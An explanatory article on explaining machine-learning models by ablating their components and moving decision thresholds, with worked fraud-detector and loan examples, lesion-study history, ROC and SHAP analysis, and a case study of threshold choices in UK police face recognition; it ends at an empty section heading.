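# Explaining a model by changing its thresholds and removing its parts

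## How changing a model's parts can explain its outputs

Perturbation is a way of explaining what a trained machine-learning model does by deliberately changing something inside it and comparing the outputs before and after. The change may be slight, such as moving the cutoff that turns a number into a yes or a no, or drastic, such as deleting a whole stage of the calculation. If the outputs change, the altered part has some bearing on them, but it is hard to tell what else the result shows.

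A machine-learning model is a calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training makes small adjustments to the weights until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Many models that sort cases into two kinds first compute a *score* for each case, such as a number from 0 to 1 for how much a card payment resembles fraud. A score at or above the *decision threshold* counts as a yes. The *margin* is the distance between the score and the threshold.

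A neural network computes its output with many small units called *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. A *layer* is a group of neurons that compute in parallel, and the network runs its layers in order.

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a kind of network that handles text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. Part of that output comes from *attention heads*, which move information from one token's position to another's. The rest comes from a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding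 AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the stream after any layer as the sum of the starting list and everything the heads and neuron blocks have added so far. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into *logits*, one raw score for each token that could come next, and then into probabilities.

A *component* is any part of a network that a researcher can change separately, such as a layer, a head, a neuron or a single weight. Researchers *ablate* a component when they disable it, either by deleting it or by replacing its output with something uninformative.

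### The recipe

Call the intact model f and the changed model f′. The researcher picks an output measure M, a single number that captures the behaviour in question (the fraud score, the logit of the correct answer, the share of test questions the model gets right), runs both models on the same inputs and reports

M(f) − M(f′)

The result is positive if the change lowers M, the quantity being measured. Barez and colleagues define this result for one input and then average it over a set of inputs that bring out the behaviour, since a part can matter a great deal for one prompt and hardly at all for another. The researcher has to choose which component to change, what to replace it with, which M to measure and which inputs to run, and the answer can depend on any of these choices.

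Most explanation tools change the input rather than the model's parts. Occlusion, an early method for image classifiers, covers part of a picture with a grey square and records how the prediction changes. Two widely used successors are LIME, which switches input features on and off and fits a simple linear formula to the results, and SHAP, which estimates what each feature contributes on average when added to different subsets of the others. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that these methods and component tests share techniques and differ mainly in what they target. It adds a third target, the training data, which researchers test by deleting an example and retraining the model.

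What we can learn still depends on what we change. Blanking out the merchant's country on a payment record shows whether the country affects the fraud score. It leaves the model unchanged and doesn't show which layer handles the country, or how. Two models could give the same output for every altered input but compute it in quite different ways.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide the study of a model's internals into observation and intervention. A typical observational tool is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the numbers inside a layer. A successful probe shows that the layer contains this information, but observation alone doesn't show whether the network uses it.

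### A fraud detector with three layers

A hypothetical fraud detector starts its score for one card payment at 0.10. Its three layers add 0.30, 0.05 and 0.25, bringing the score to 0.70. The detector flags the payment because the score is 0.10 above the threshold of 0.60.

| Change | Score | Drop in score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | – | yes |
| Remove layer 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | no |
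| Remove layer 2 | 0.65 | 0.05 | yes |
| Remove layer 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | no |
| Raise threshold to 0.75 | 0.70 | 0 | no |

If M is the score, layer 1 matters most, layer 3 slightly less and layer 2 very little. If M is the verdict (1 for flagged, 0 for not flagged), layers 1 and 3 tie, and layer 2 gets a zero because the 0.05 it contributed to the score was smaller than the margin. If the threshold had been 0.68, removing layer 2 would have flipped the verdict too.

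Raising the threshold to 0.75 has the same effect on the verdict as removing layer 1, but leaves the score at 0.70. A researcher can therefore learn from a threshold test how close this payment's score was to the threshold, but not how the layers produced that score.

The arithmetic in the table assumes that layers 2 and 3 add 0.05 and 0.25 whether or not layer 1 has run. In a real network, layer 1 alters the stream from which they take their input, so removing layer 1 can change their outputs, sometimes in a way that makes up for part of what layer 1 contributed.

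### Sensitivity, need and reliance

If the table came from a real detector, a researcher might report that the score is sensitive to layer 1, that layer 1 is necessary for flagging this payment, or that the detector relies on layer 1 to spot fraud. These are different claims, but they are easy to confuse.

The recipe measures sensitivity, meaning that the output changed when somebody changed the part. Need means that the behaviour disappears when the part is removed, and a 0.05 drop in a score is far too small to show this. Reliance means that the intact model uses the part to produce the behaviour, which is usually what people wanted to know.

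Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, consider a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If a researcher overwrites the activity at one layer and the rate of refusal changes, the experiment supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new kinds of attack.

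Changing something inside a model can alter its output even if the model does not normally rely on it, and removing a part can leave the output unchanged even if the model does use that part. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites an illusion of the first kind, in which a researcher flips a network's behaviour by overwriting activity along a direction that the unperturbed network does not use. The paper also constructs a case of the second kind, in which several parts carry the same information and any one of them is enough to produce the behaviour, so the behaviour survives the removal of any single part.

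### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Researchers have stricter words for what a removal can show. A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, *sufficient* if the behaviour survives with that component alone, and *specific* to the behaviour if its removal harms nothing else. Barez and colleagues turn each of these into a number. With S for the component or group of components under test, and every M an average over inputs:

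- Necessity = 1 − M(model without S) / M(intact model)
- Sufficiency = M(model with only S active) / M(intact model)
- Specificity = size of the effect on the target behaviour / summed sizes of the effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours

For the fraud detector, layer 1 has a necessity of 1 − 0.40/0.70, or about 0.43. With layer 1 alone the score is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, which makes its sufficiency 0.57. The starting value inflates this figure, because the score is still 0.10 with every layer off, which gives a sufficiency of 0.14 with no layers at all. Barez and colleagues recommend running the same tests on random components of matched size, which would reveal this effect. Measured by the detector's verdict instead of its score, layer 1 is necessary but not sufficient. Layers 1 and 3 together are both necessary and sufficient, since the score reaches 0.65 with only those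 two layers and falls to 0.15 without them.

Measuring specificity requires testing at least one other behaviour. Suppose the detector also scores payments for mistyped addresses, and removing layer 1 lowers that score by 0.10, compared with 0.30 for the fraud score. The specificity of layer 1 to fraud is then 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75. This figure depends on which other behaviours are tested as controls. A component whose removal damages every behaviour would still have a specificity of 1 if only fraud were tested.

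Barez and colleagues say that a circuit, meaning a group of components and the connections between them, is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) qualifies the terms "necessary" and "sufficient". It says that ablation suggests necessity on a particular distribution of inputs, while steering, which means adding a chosen pattern of activity to the network, suggests sufficiency in a particular context. Steering can produce a behaviour by skipping the earlier computation that normally leads to it, in which case its success shows little about how the behaviour ordinarily arises.

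### From damaged brains to damaged networks

This reasoning is older than computers. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Jean Pierre Flourens systematically destroyed parts of animal brains, and Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke later tied specific impairments in patients to damage in specific places. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) describes the most famous modern case, the patient H.M., whom Brenda Milner and colleagues studied. Surgery had removed tissue from his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. Afterward he had severe trouble forming new memories, and researchers inferred that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a formal theory of experiments on network internals, presents ablation as the counterpart of these lesion studies.

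Neuroscientists also had their own version of specificity. *Methods matter*, a primer on techniques for disabling brain tissue in animals, describes the *dissociation*, in which a lesion impairs function A and spares function B. A *double dissociation* adds a lesion elsewhere that impairs B and spares A. The second lesion rules out the possibility that the first impaired only A because A is more fragile than B.

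Brain researchers ran into the same trouble. Genon and colleagues recount that researchers long treated lesions as the gold standard for finding necessary regions and brain imaging as the best way to find sufficient ones. They hoped that combining the two would identify the regions that were both, but later abandoned that hope in favour of the principle of degeneracy, which holds that different systems in the brain can produce the same behaviour. Some functions, perhaps all, may have no single region that is both necessary and sufficient.

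Grobstein, quoted in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, drew the harsher conclusion that lesions can prove that a circuit is adequate for a behaviour, but never that it is necessary. If an animal still performs the behaviour after the damage, the surviving tissue is enough, but if it fails, the damage may have disturbed a distant region that was capable of producing the behaviour. The paper itself is less strict, and accepts inferences to necessity where the link between lesion and symptom does not change over time or vary between individuals.

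Artificial networks remove some of these obstacles. Genon and colleagues point out that a patient may have had undetected problems before the lesion, which nobody can check now. A researcher can run the intact and damaged versions of a network on identical inputs, then put the missing part back.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, brought the word *ablation* into the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. The method requires a system that degrades gracefully, meaning that it keeps working, if less well, with a piece missing. If a program crashes whichever piece is removed, every piece looks equally indispensable and the test cannot rank them. The additive residual stream helps a model degrade gracefully, because deleting one term still leaves a sum that later layers can process.

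### Removing a part, or retraining without it

*Ablation study* has a second, very common meaning. The designer of a new network trains it once with a module and once without, then compares the accuracy to show that the module is useful. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) observed that ablation studies of networks mostly altered the structure or implementation, which differs from removing parts of a trained network. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) found that researchers still often run ablation studies to justify design choices after the fact, with little interest in how the model works internally.

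The two procedures can give very different results. Deleting layer 1 from the trained fraud detector lowers the payment's score from 0.70 to 0.40. A new detector trained with only two layers may still score the payment at 0.70, because training can spread the missing layer's work across both. That would show that two layers are enough for a good detector, but it wouldn't be evidence about what layer 1 does in the three-layer detector. Retraining also changes the other weights, so for the purpose of explanation the result is a different model.

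*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports experiments that damaged two trained image networks to study how they represent what they have learned, then trained the damaged networks further to see whether they could recover. If a network regains its accuracy after more training, the missing part was replaceable. Only the measurement taken before the extra training is evidence of whether the undamaged network had been using that part.

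## Moving the decision threshold

The easiest part of a classifier to change is its decision threshold, because moving it leaves every weight and every score as it was. With s(x) for the score of case x and t for the threshold, the rule is

yes if s(x) ≥ t, otherwise no

Suppose a lender raises the threshold from t to t′. A decision changes only if the score was high enough before and is too low now, so the cases that flip are exactly those with

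t ≤ s(x) < t′

All of them go from yes to no, including any case that scores exactly t. A case that scores exactly t′ stays a yes. If the lender later lowers the threshold back to t, the same cases return to yes.

Ten loan applicants might have scores of 0.12, 0.31, 0.44, 0.48, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.71, 0.83 and 0.94. With a threshold of 0.50, the lender approves six. With a threshold of 0.60, it approves three, because the applicants with scores of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58 are now rejected. Raising the threshold to 0.70 changes no decisions, because nobody scored between 0.60 and 0.70.

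With many applicants, we can express this as a rate. Let F(t) be the share of cases that score below t. The yes-rate is then 1 − F(t), and raising the threshold by a small amount δ lowers it by F(t + δ) − F(t), which is roughly f(t) × δ, where f(t) is the density of scores at t, or the share of cases per unit of score. The sensitivity of the yes-rate to the threshold is therefore −f(t), which is negative because a higher threshold means fewer approvals. In the example, three-tenths of the applicants score between 0.50 and 0.60, an average density of 3, and none score between 0.60 and 0.70, a density of 0. A lender with 100,000 applicants and a density of 3 around its threshold would refuse about 3,000 more people for every 0.01 it added to the threshold.

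The effect therefore depends as much on the applicants as on the model. If a recession pushes many people's scores toward 0.50, the same 0.01 shift in the threshold will flip more decisions, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Margins

An applicant's margin, the distance between their score and the threshold, determines how far the threshold must move to change their decision. At a threshold of 0.50, the applicants who scored 0.48 and 0.52 both have a margin of 0.02, while the one who scored 0.94 has a margin of 0.44. Because the rule approves scores equal to the threshold, an approved applicant stays approved unless the threshold rises by more than their margin, and a refused applicant is approved once it falls by their full margin.

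The size of a margin depends on the units of the score, so a wide margin is not always a sign of confidence. Suppose the lender squares all ten scores and the threshold, which becomes 0.25. Squaring positive numbers keeps them in order, so every decision stays the same, but the margins change. Before squaring, the applicant on 0.12 was farther from the threshold than the applicant on 0.83 (0.38 against 0.33). Afterward, their margins are about 0.24 and 0.44, and the refusal looks like the closer call. Comparing margins makes most sense when the scores are calibrated, so that about 80% of the people who score 0.8 repay.

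### False positives, false negatives and the ROC curve

The number of approvals doesn't show how many were correct. Suppose that the applicants who scored 0.48, 0.55, 0.71, 0.83 and 0.94 would repay a loan and the other five would not. A real lender rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Approving somebody who won't repay is a false positive, and refusing somebody who would is a false negative. The true positive rate is the share of good payers who get a loan, and the false positive rate is the share of bad payers who get one.

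| Threshold | Approved | True positive rate | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) treats the true positive rate and the false positive rate as areas. One curve shows the distribution of scores among the positives, and another shows it among the negatives. Each rate is the area under its own curve from the threshold upward. Raising the threshold can shrink both areas but cannot enlarge either, so the lender can't use it to cut false positives without risking more false negatives.

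The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. It starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that nobody passes, and ends at (1, 1), where everybody does. Its shape doesn't depend on how common good payers are, because each rate is calculated within one class, but the share of approvals that turn out well does. At a threshold of 0.50, that share is four in six. If bad payers were four times as common as good ones and both rates stayed the same, the share would fall to one in three.

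The lender still has to choose a threshold from the curve. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), which calls the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter", considers the default of 0.5 appropriate when the two classes are about equally common and the two kinds of error about equally serious. One common alternative is to maximise the Youden index, which is the difference in the table's last column. Another is to pick the point on the curve closest to the perfect corner, where the true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 0. Here 0.45 and 0.60 tie on both criteria, but the lender can choose between them by comparing profits. If a good loan earns one unit and a bad one loses five, the lender loses 5 units at 0.45 and earns 3 at 0.60. If a bad loan loses only half a unit, the lender earns 4 units at 0.45 and still earns 3 at 0.60.

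The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is a popular way to summarise all the thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen good payer outscores a randomly chosen bad one. Here that happens in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, proves that the AUC is also one half plus an average of the Youden index, with each range of thresholds weighted by the share of cases that score there. For the ten applicants, the index in the nine gaps between neighbouring scores is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Each gap has a weight of 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 falls on approving everybody or nobody, where the index is zero. The average is therefore 0.38, and adding 0.5 gives 0.88 again.

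The AUC counts the narrow gap between 0.48 and 0.52 exactly as much as the wide one between 0.12 and 0.31, and for a lender that only sets its threshold near 0.5, it mostly averages over thresholds the lender will never use. The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. Baranovski shows that, for an ideal forecast, it gives equal weight to every risk threshold between 0 and 1. So if the cases fall into three levels with true probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the cutoff between the lower two has a weight of 0.2 and the cutoff between the upper two has a weight of 0.6. Two summaries of the same model can therefore disagree simply because they weight the thresholds differently.

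### One threshold, two groups

Now divide the same ten applicants into two groups of five.

| Group | Scores | Average | Approved at 0.50 | Approved at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.71 | 0.56 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| B | 0.12, 0.31, 0.48, 0.83, 0.94 | 0.54 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The two groups have almost equal average scores, and the same threshold applies to everyone. But group A's scores bunch in the middle and group B's lie toward the ends, so raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 removes three of group A's four approvals and none of group B's. Group A goes from having twice as many approvals as group B to having half as many.

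The errors are also split unevenly between the groups. At a threshold of 0.50, both of the lender's bad loans go to group A, and the one good payer it refuses, who scored 0.48, is in group B. The pooled rates in the earlier table don't show this. Sameni warns that such measures contain little information about subgroups, and that a classifier can outperform another at every threshold on the whole population and still do worse on a subgroup.

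One response is to adjust the scores for group membership. *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* (2026) proves that, under its definition of a corrected score, the ROC curve within any one demographic group is the same before and after the correction. For example, subtracting 0.05 from every score in group A keeps that group in the same order, so it has the same effect as raising group A's threshold by 0.05. The lender can move approvals from one group to the other this way, but it gets no better at telling the good payers in group A from the bad ones. The same arithmetic applies to face recognition, where the score measures how similar two photographs are.

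### Models that no threshold can tell apart

A sweep tries every possible threshold. For ten applicants with ten different scores, it can produce only eleven of the 1,024 conceivable lists of approvals: nobody, the top applicant, the top two, and so on up to all ten. The order of the scores alone determines which eleven.

If a second model ranks the applicants in the same order, then every threshold on the first model has a matching threshold on the second that gives the same approvals. If the second model's score is h(s(x)) for some strictly increasing function h, then h(s(x)) ≥ h(t) exactly when s(x) ≥ t. The matching threshold may be a different number. If the lender squares the scores but leaves the threshold at 0.50, it approves three people instead of six. Over the whole sweep, however, the two models produce identical lists. For the same reason, as *LxCIM* (2025) notes, performance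 measures that use only the ranks of the scores do not change under any order-preserving transformation.

This argument holds however the two models compute their scores. One could add up income and repayment history while the other looks up the applicant's postcode. If both ranked the applicants in the same order, every approval list would match, and so would the ROC curve and the AUC. The ROC curve alone is weaker evidence than the approval lists. If the applicants at 0.83 and 0.94, who would both repay, swapped scores, the curve would not change, but a different person would get the only loan at a threshold of 0.90.

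Sameni points out that once a classifier is trained and applied to a fixed set of cases, only its threshold can still be changed. By changing it, a researcher can learn how the decision rule works and how the scores are spread out but, as with the fraud detector, not how the model arrived at any particular score.

### Explaining a score and explaining a decision

One might conclude that an explanation can ignore the threshold altogether. On this view, once we know which features produced the score, we also know which ones produced the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that this is a mistake. Their simplest example has three features, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score is

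A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

and the threshold is 1. With all three features present the score is 22 and the decision is yes. To get the SHAP weights, they add the features one at a time in each of the six possible orders and average how much the score rises when each one joins. A₃ gets a weight of 10, and A₁ and A₂ get 6 each. Yet A₃ never affects the decision. If A₁ or A₂ is present, the score reaches 1 without any help from A₃, and if both are absent, A₃ adds nothing.

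A₃ is irrelevant here because of where the threshold is. Removing A₃ lowers the score from 22 to 2, which is still a yes. With a threshold of 5, the same removal would turn the yes into a no. The SHAP weights for the score would be 6, 6 and 10 in both cases, because calculating them doesn't involve the threshold.

Calculating the weights for the yes-or-no decision instead of the score is an improvement, but the weights still don't show which removals flip the decision. In the original example, A₁ and A₂ now get a weight of 0.5 each and A₃ gets 0, and both A₁ and A₂ must be removed to flip the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a system with the score A₁A₂ that has the same three weights, but removing either A₁ or A₂ is enough to flip its decision. In another of their systems, removing A₃ flips the decision even though its weight is 0. The weight is 0 because A₃ pushes toward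 a yes in some orders and toward a no in others, and the two effects cancel when averaged.

The researchers prefer counterfactual explanations, each of which is a set of features such that changing all of them flips the decision but changing only some of them does not. To test the approach, they took 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a peer lending platform, trained a model on 70% of them to predict default, and simulated a lender that refused anyone with a predicted chance of default above 23%. One refused applicant had asked for more than the average loan and earned less than the average income. Replacing either figure with the average would get the loan approved. When the researchers lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, both figures had to change. The SHAP weights, calculated this time for the decision itself, were 0.5 for each figure under both thresholds.

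Moving a threshold can change the correct explanation of a decision even when the model, the applicant and the verdict stay the same. A threshold test can show this change, which cannot appear in an explanation of the score alone.

Molnar objected in 2019 that counterfactual explanations are inconvenient because a decision usually has several, while people tend to want one simple account. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that a simple account has no advantage if it is wrong about the decision, and that a user who wants only one explanation can rank them by relevance and take the first. The number of explanations also depends heavily on what replaces the original values. The decision to refuse the applicant had fifteen explanations when the researchers substituted population averages, but only one, that the applicant's income was too low, when they substituted values typical of similar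 applicants whom the lender had approved.

Explaining the score can also be useful. In the three-feature example, A₃ supplies 20 of the 21 points by which the score exceeds the threshold. Someone who expects the threshold to rise would want to know this, but the only counterfactual explanation of the decision, {A₁, A₂}, omits A₃. Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept that the designers of importance weights never meant them to explain decisions. Their criticism holds against the common practice of using the weights for that purpose.

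### Thresholds inside the model

Many models contain thresholds of their own, and shifting one of these changes the score itself. A decision tree is the plainest case. It sorts a case by a series of questions, each of which compares one feature with a fixed number called a split point, and the last answer determines the score. Consider a small, made-up tree for loans:

- If income is at least $30,000, it checks the applicant's debts. The score is 0.81 if they are below 40% of income and 0.55 if not.
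- If income is lower, it checks how long the applicant has been in the same job. The score is 0.62 for five years or more and 0.22 for less.

Now raise the income split from $30,000 to $30,500. Here is what happens to three applicants who all earn $30,400.

| Debts as share of income | Years in job | Score, split at $30,000 | Score, split at $30,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 25% | 8 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
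| 50% | 8 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The flip rule still applies, so the score can change only for people with incomes from $30,000 up to but not including $30,500. Their scores can change a lot, because a tree sends each case wholly down one branch, and the other branch may test something quite different. The first applicant's two years in the job had no effect on the score until the split moved by more than the applicant's $400 margin, and then they lowered it to 0.22.

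The third applicant's score goes up, so the direction of the change depends on the branches as well as on which way the split moved. The applicants' order can also change, which never happens when only the final decision threshold moves. Shifting an internal threshold can therefore reveal a difference between two models that sweeping the final threshold would not show. Scores jump much less in systems that average many trees. If this were one of a hundred trees, the first applicant's average would fall by only about 0.006.

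Neurons have thresholds too. Around 1960 Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford developed the Adaline, short for adaptive linear neuron. Its inputs are all +1 or −1, and it outputs +1 if their weighted sum is above a threshold and −1 if the sum is below it. Dzwonczyk (1991), in *Quantitative Failure Models of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, explains how to turn this threshold into an ordinary weight. The designer adds an input that is always +1 and gives it a weight equal to minus the threshold. The output then depends only on whether the new total is positive or negative. People now call this extra weight a bias.

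With two inputs, both weights equal to 1 and a bias of −1, the neuron outputs +1 only if both inputs are +1, so it computes a logical AND. With a bias of +1, it outputs +1 if at least one input is +1, which is a logical OR. For the AND neuron, the totals for the four possible inputs are 1, −1, −1 and −3. All of them are at least 1 away from zero, so the bias can change by less than 1 without changing any output.

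McGahan and Treado (1964), in *Pattern Recognition and Classification Using Adaptive Linear Neuron Devices*, describe the same thing geometrically. If we plot the inputs as points, a line separates those that give +1 from those that give −1. Changing the bias moves the line without changing its slope, which depends only on the other weights. Since the components of these machines drifted, they suggested training the device to leave a buffer zone on each side of the line. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) has an exact version of this buffer. The totals in its neurons are whole numbers and the cutoff lies halfway between −1 and 0, so no disturbance smaller than one half can alter any output, though a disturbance of exactly one half can if a neuron's total is −1.

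Neurons in today's networks mostly respond gradually. For example, a neuron that turns negative sums into zero might have a weighted sum of 0.30 before the bias is added. With a bias of −0.25, its output is 0.05. As the bias falls to −0.30, the output shrinks gradually to 0, and it stays there if the bias falls further. Even so, changing a bias is very different from changing a decision threshold, because later layers may respond to the neuron's changed output.

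Widrow's group also asked how often an error in a neuron's weights would change its output, a practical concern when each weight was the setting of a physical component. Yeung, Cloete and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Neural Networks*, trace the field of sensitivity analysis for networks to this work in the 1960s. An error in the weights tilts the separating line, or the separating plane when there are more inputs, by some angle φ, and the output flips for inputs between the old and new positions. (A change of bias also counts as a tilt, because the calculation treats the constant input as one more dimension.) Widrow's student Hoff showed that, when there are many inputs, the possible input patterns are spread almost evenly in all directions, so the output flips for a share of about φ/π of them.

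Dzwonczyk used this result to calculate the damage from particular faults. If one weight w drops to zero, then sin φ = |w|/L, where L is the length of the weight vector. For a neuron with 100 equal weights, the ratio is 0.1, the angle is about 5.7 degrees, and about 3.2% of input patterns give the wrong output. Reversing the weight's sign instead of setting it to zero doubles the angle and raises the share of wrong outputs to 6.4%.

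*Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors* (Stevenson, Winter and Widrow, 1990) gives an approximate formula for the chance of an output error in a network with several layers. The chance rises with the number of layers and the percentage change in the weights, but hardly depends on the number of neurons per layer or weights per neuron once these reach about a hundred. *Computation of Adalines´ sensitivity to weight perturbation* (Zeng, Wang and Zhang, 2006) gives an algorithm for calculating the error rate of a single Adaline over all its possible inputs.

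The formula averages over all possible inputs, but real inputs are not spread evenly, so its prediction can be far from what happens in use. If many real inputs bring a neuron's total close to zero, a small error will flip many more outputs than the formula predicts. Similarly, moving the lender's threshold had the largest effect where applicants' scores were crowded together.

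## Threshold tests of face recognition systems

Police face recognition is one of the few areas where researchers have published what happens to real decisions when the threshold changes. The software turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. In a search, it compares one photograph, called the probe, with every photograph in a database and returns those that score above the threshold.

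### The Police National Database

Britain's Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Police search it by face to identify people in images from CCTV, phones and doorbell cameras, around 25,000 times a month according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the search software, which is made by Cognitec, and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

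The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from actors' agencies and the police cadets. Its database contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches, the database also held another photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so anyone the software returned was a mistake. The *false positive identification rate* is the share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one person.

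With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But software with no threshold always returns somebody, so it gets every search for an absent person wrong. The next table shows the results at different thresholds. All figures are percentages, and all columns after the second are false positive identification rates.

| Threshold | True matches found | All | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
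|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 | 26.8 |

Whether a higher threshold makes the system fairer depends on how we compare the groups. White women's false positive rate was 14.9% at a threshold of 0.70, 3.2% at 0.75 and 0.1% at 0.80. Between 0.70 and 0.80, the gap between Black and white women shrank from 57 percentage points to 10, while the ratio of their rates grew from about 5 to about 100. The gap seems the better guide to harm because it reflects how many extra people the software wrongly picks out. The ratio is also imprecise, since the 0.04% rate for white subjects has a standard error of 0.04%, and a rate equals its standard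 error when only one person in the group has any false positives.

At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the rate of true matches became unequal. The software found the true match for 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of white subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. Black men had the lowest rate, 83.0%, compared with 98.9% at a threshold of 0.80. So about 16% of the searches for Black men had a true match that scored between 0.80 and 0.90.

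These rates also depend on the size of the database, because each search in the test makes 180,000 comparisons and a single high score is enough to produce a false match. A rate of 2.7% means at least one false match for about every 6.7 million comparisons. The police database is roughly a hundred times larger than the one in the test. If its photographs were similar, a search at a threshold of 0.80 for somebody who wasn't in it would return about three wrong photographs on average.

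A false match can make someone in the database a suspect, and that person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the probe. Each group's share of the false matches therefore depends heavily on the mix of probes. With equal numbers of probes from each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches and white men 4%. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the probes to match arrest numbers, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%.

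### Police chiefs raise the threshold, then lower it

Police chiefs knew of the problem more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. In September 2024 the chiefs learned that a review by the laboratory had found more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller, but reversed the order a month later.

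The forces had complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, the change greatly reduced the effect of bias but seriously harmed "operational effectiveness", and forces said a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and pointed out that wrong matches also waste police time.

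The drop from 56% to 14% can't settle this argument because both figures count right and wrong matches together. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only about 7 of every 99 true matches. If the same were true of police searches, most of the lost leads would have been false. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and a blurred CCTV image may score low even against the right person, so the higher threshold probably removed some good leads too. To find out how many, the police would have to follow up a sample of the matches that disappeared.

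The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office summary puts the rate of true matches at the operational setting at over 99%. The laboratory measured a rate of 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85. If the Home Office took its figure from that test, the police threshold was about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

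Later figures support this. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software, reports the police inspectorate's findings that UK police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to 31 March 2026 and that 74% of them returned at least one possible match. That is higher than the 56% from before the threshold went up, and it would be very surprising if the stricter setting were back in use.

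Officials defend these searches by saying that people check every match. According to the Home Office, a trained operator and an investigator each review the match visually, and the investigator must then look for other evidence. The council's documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people the police questioned because of a false match. The inspectorate's report of November 2026 weakens this defence. It found, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that in a small number of cases officers relied on a match too heavily.

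### The replacement algorithm

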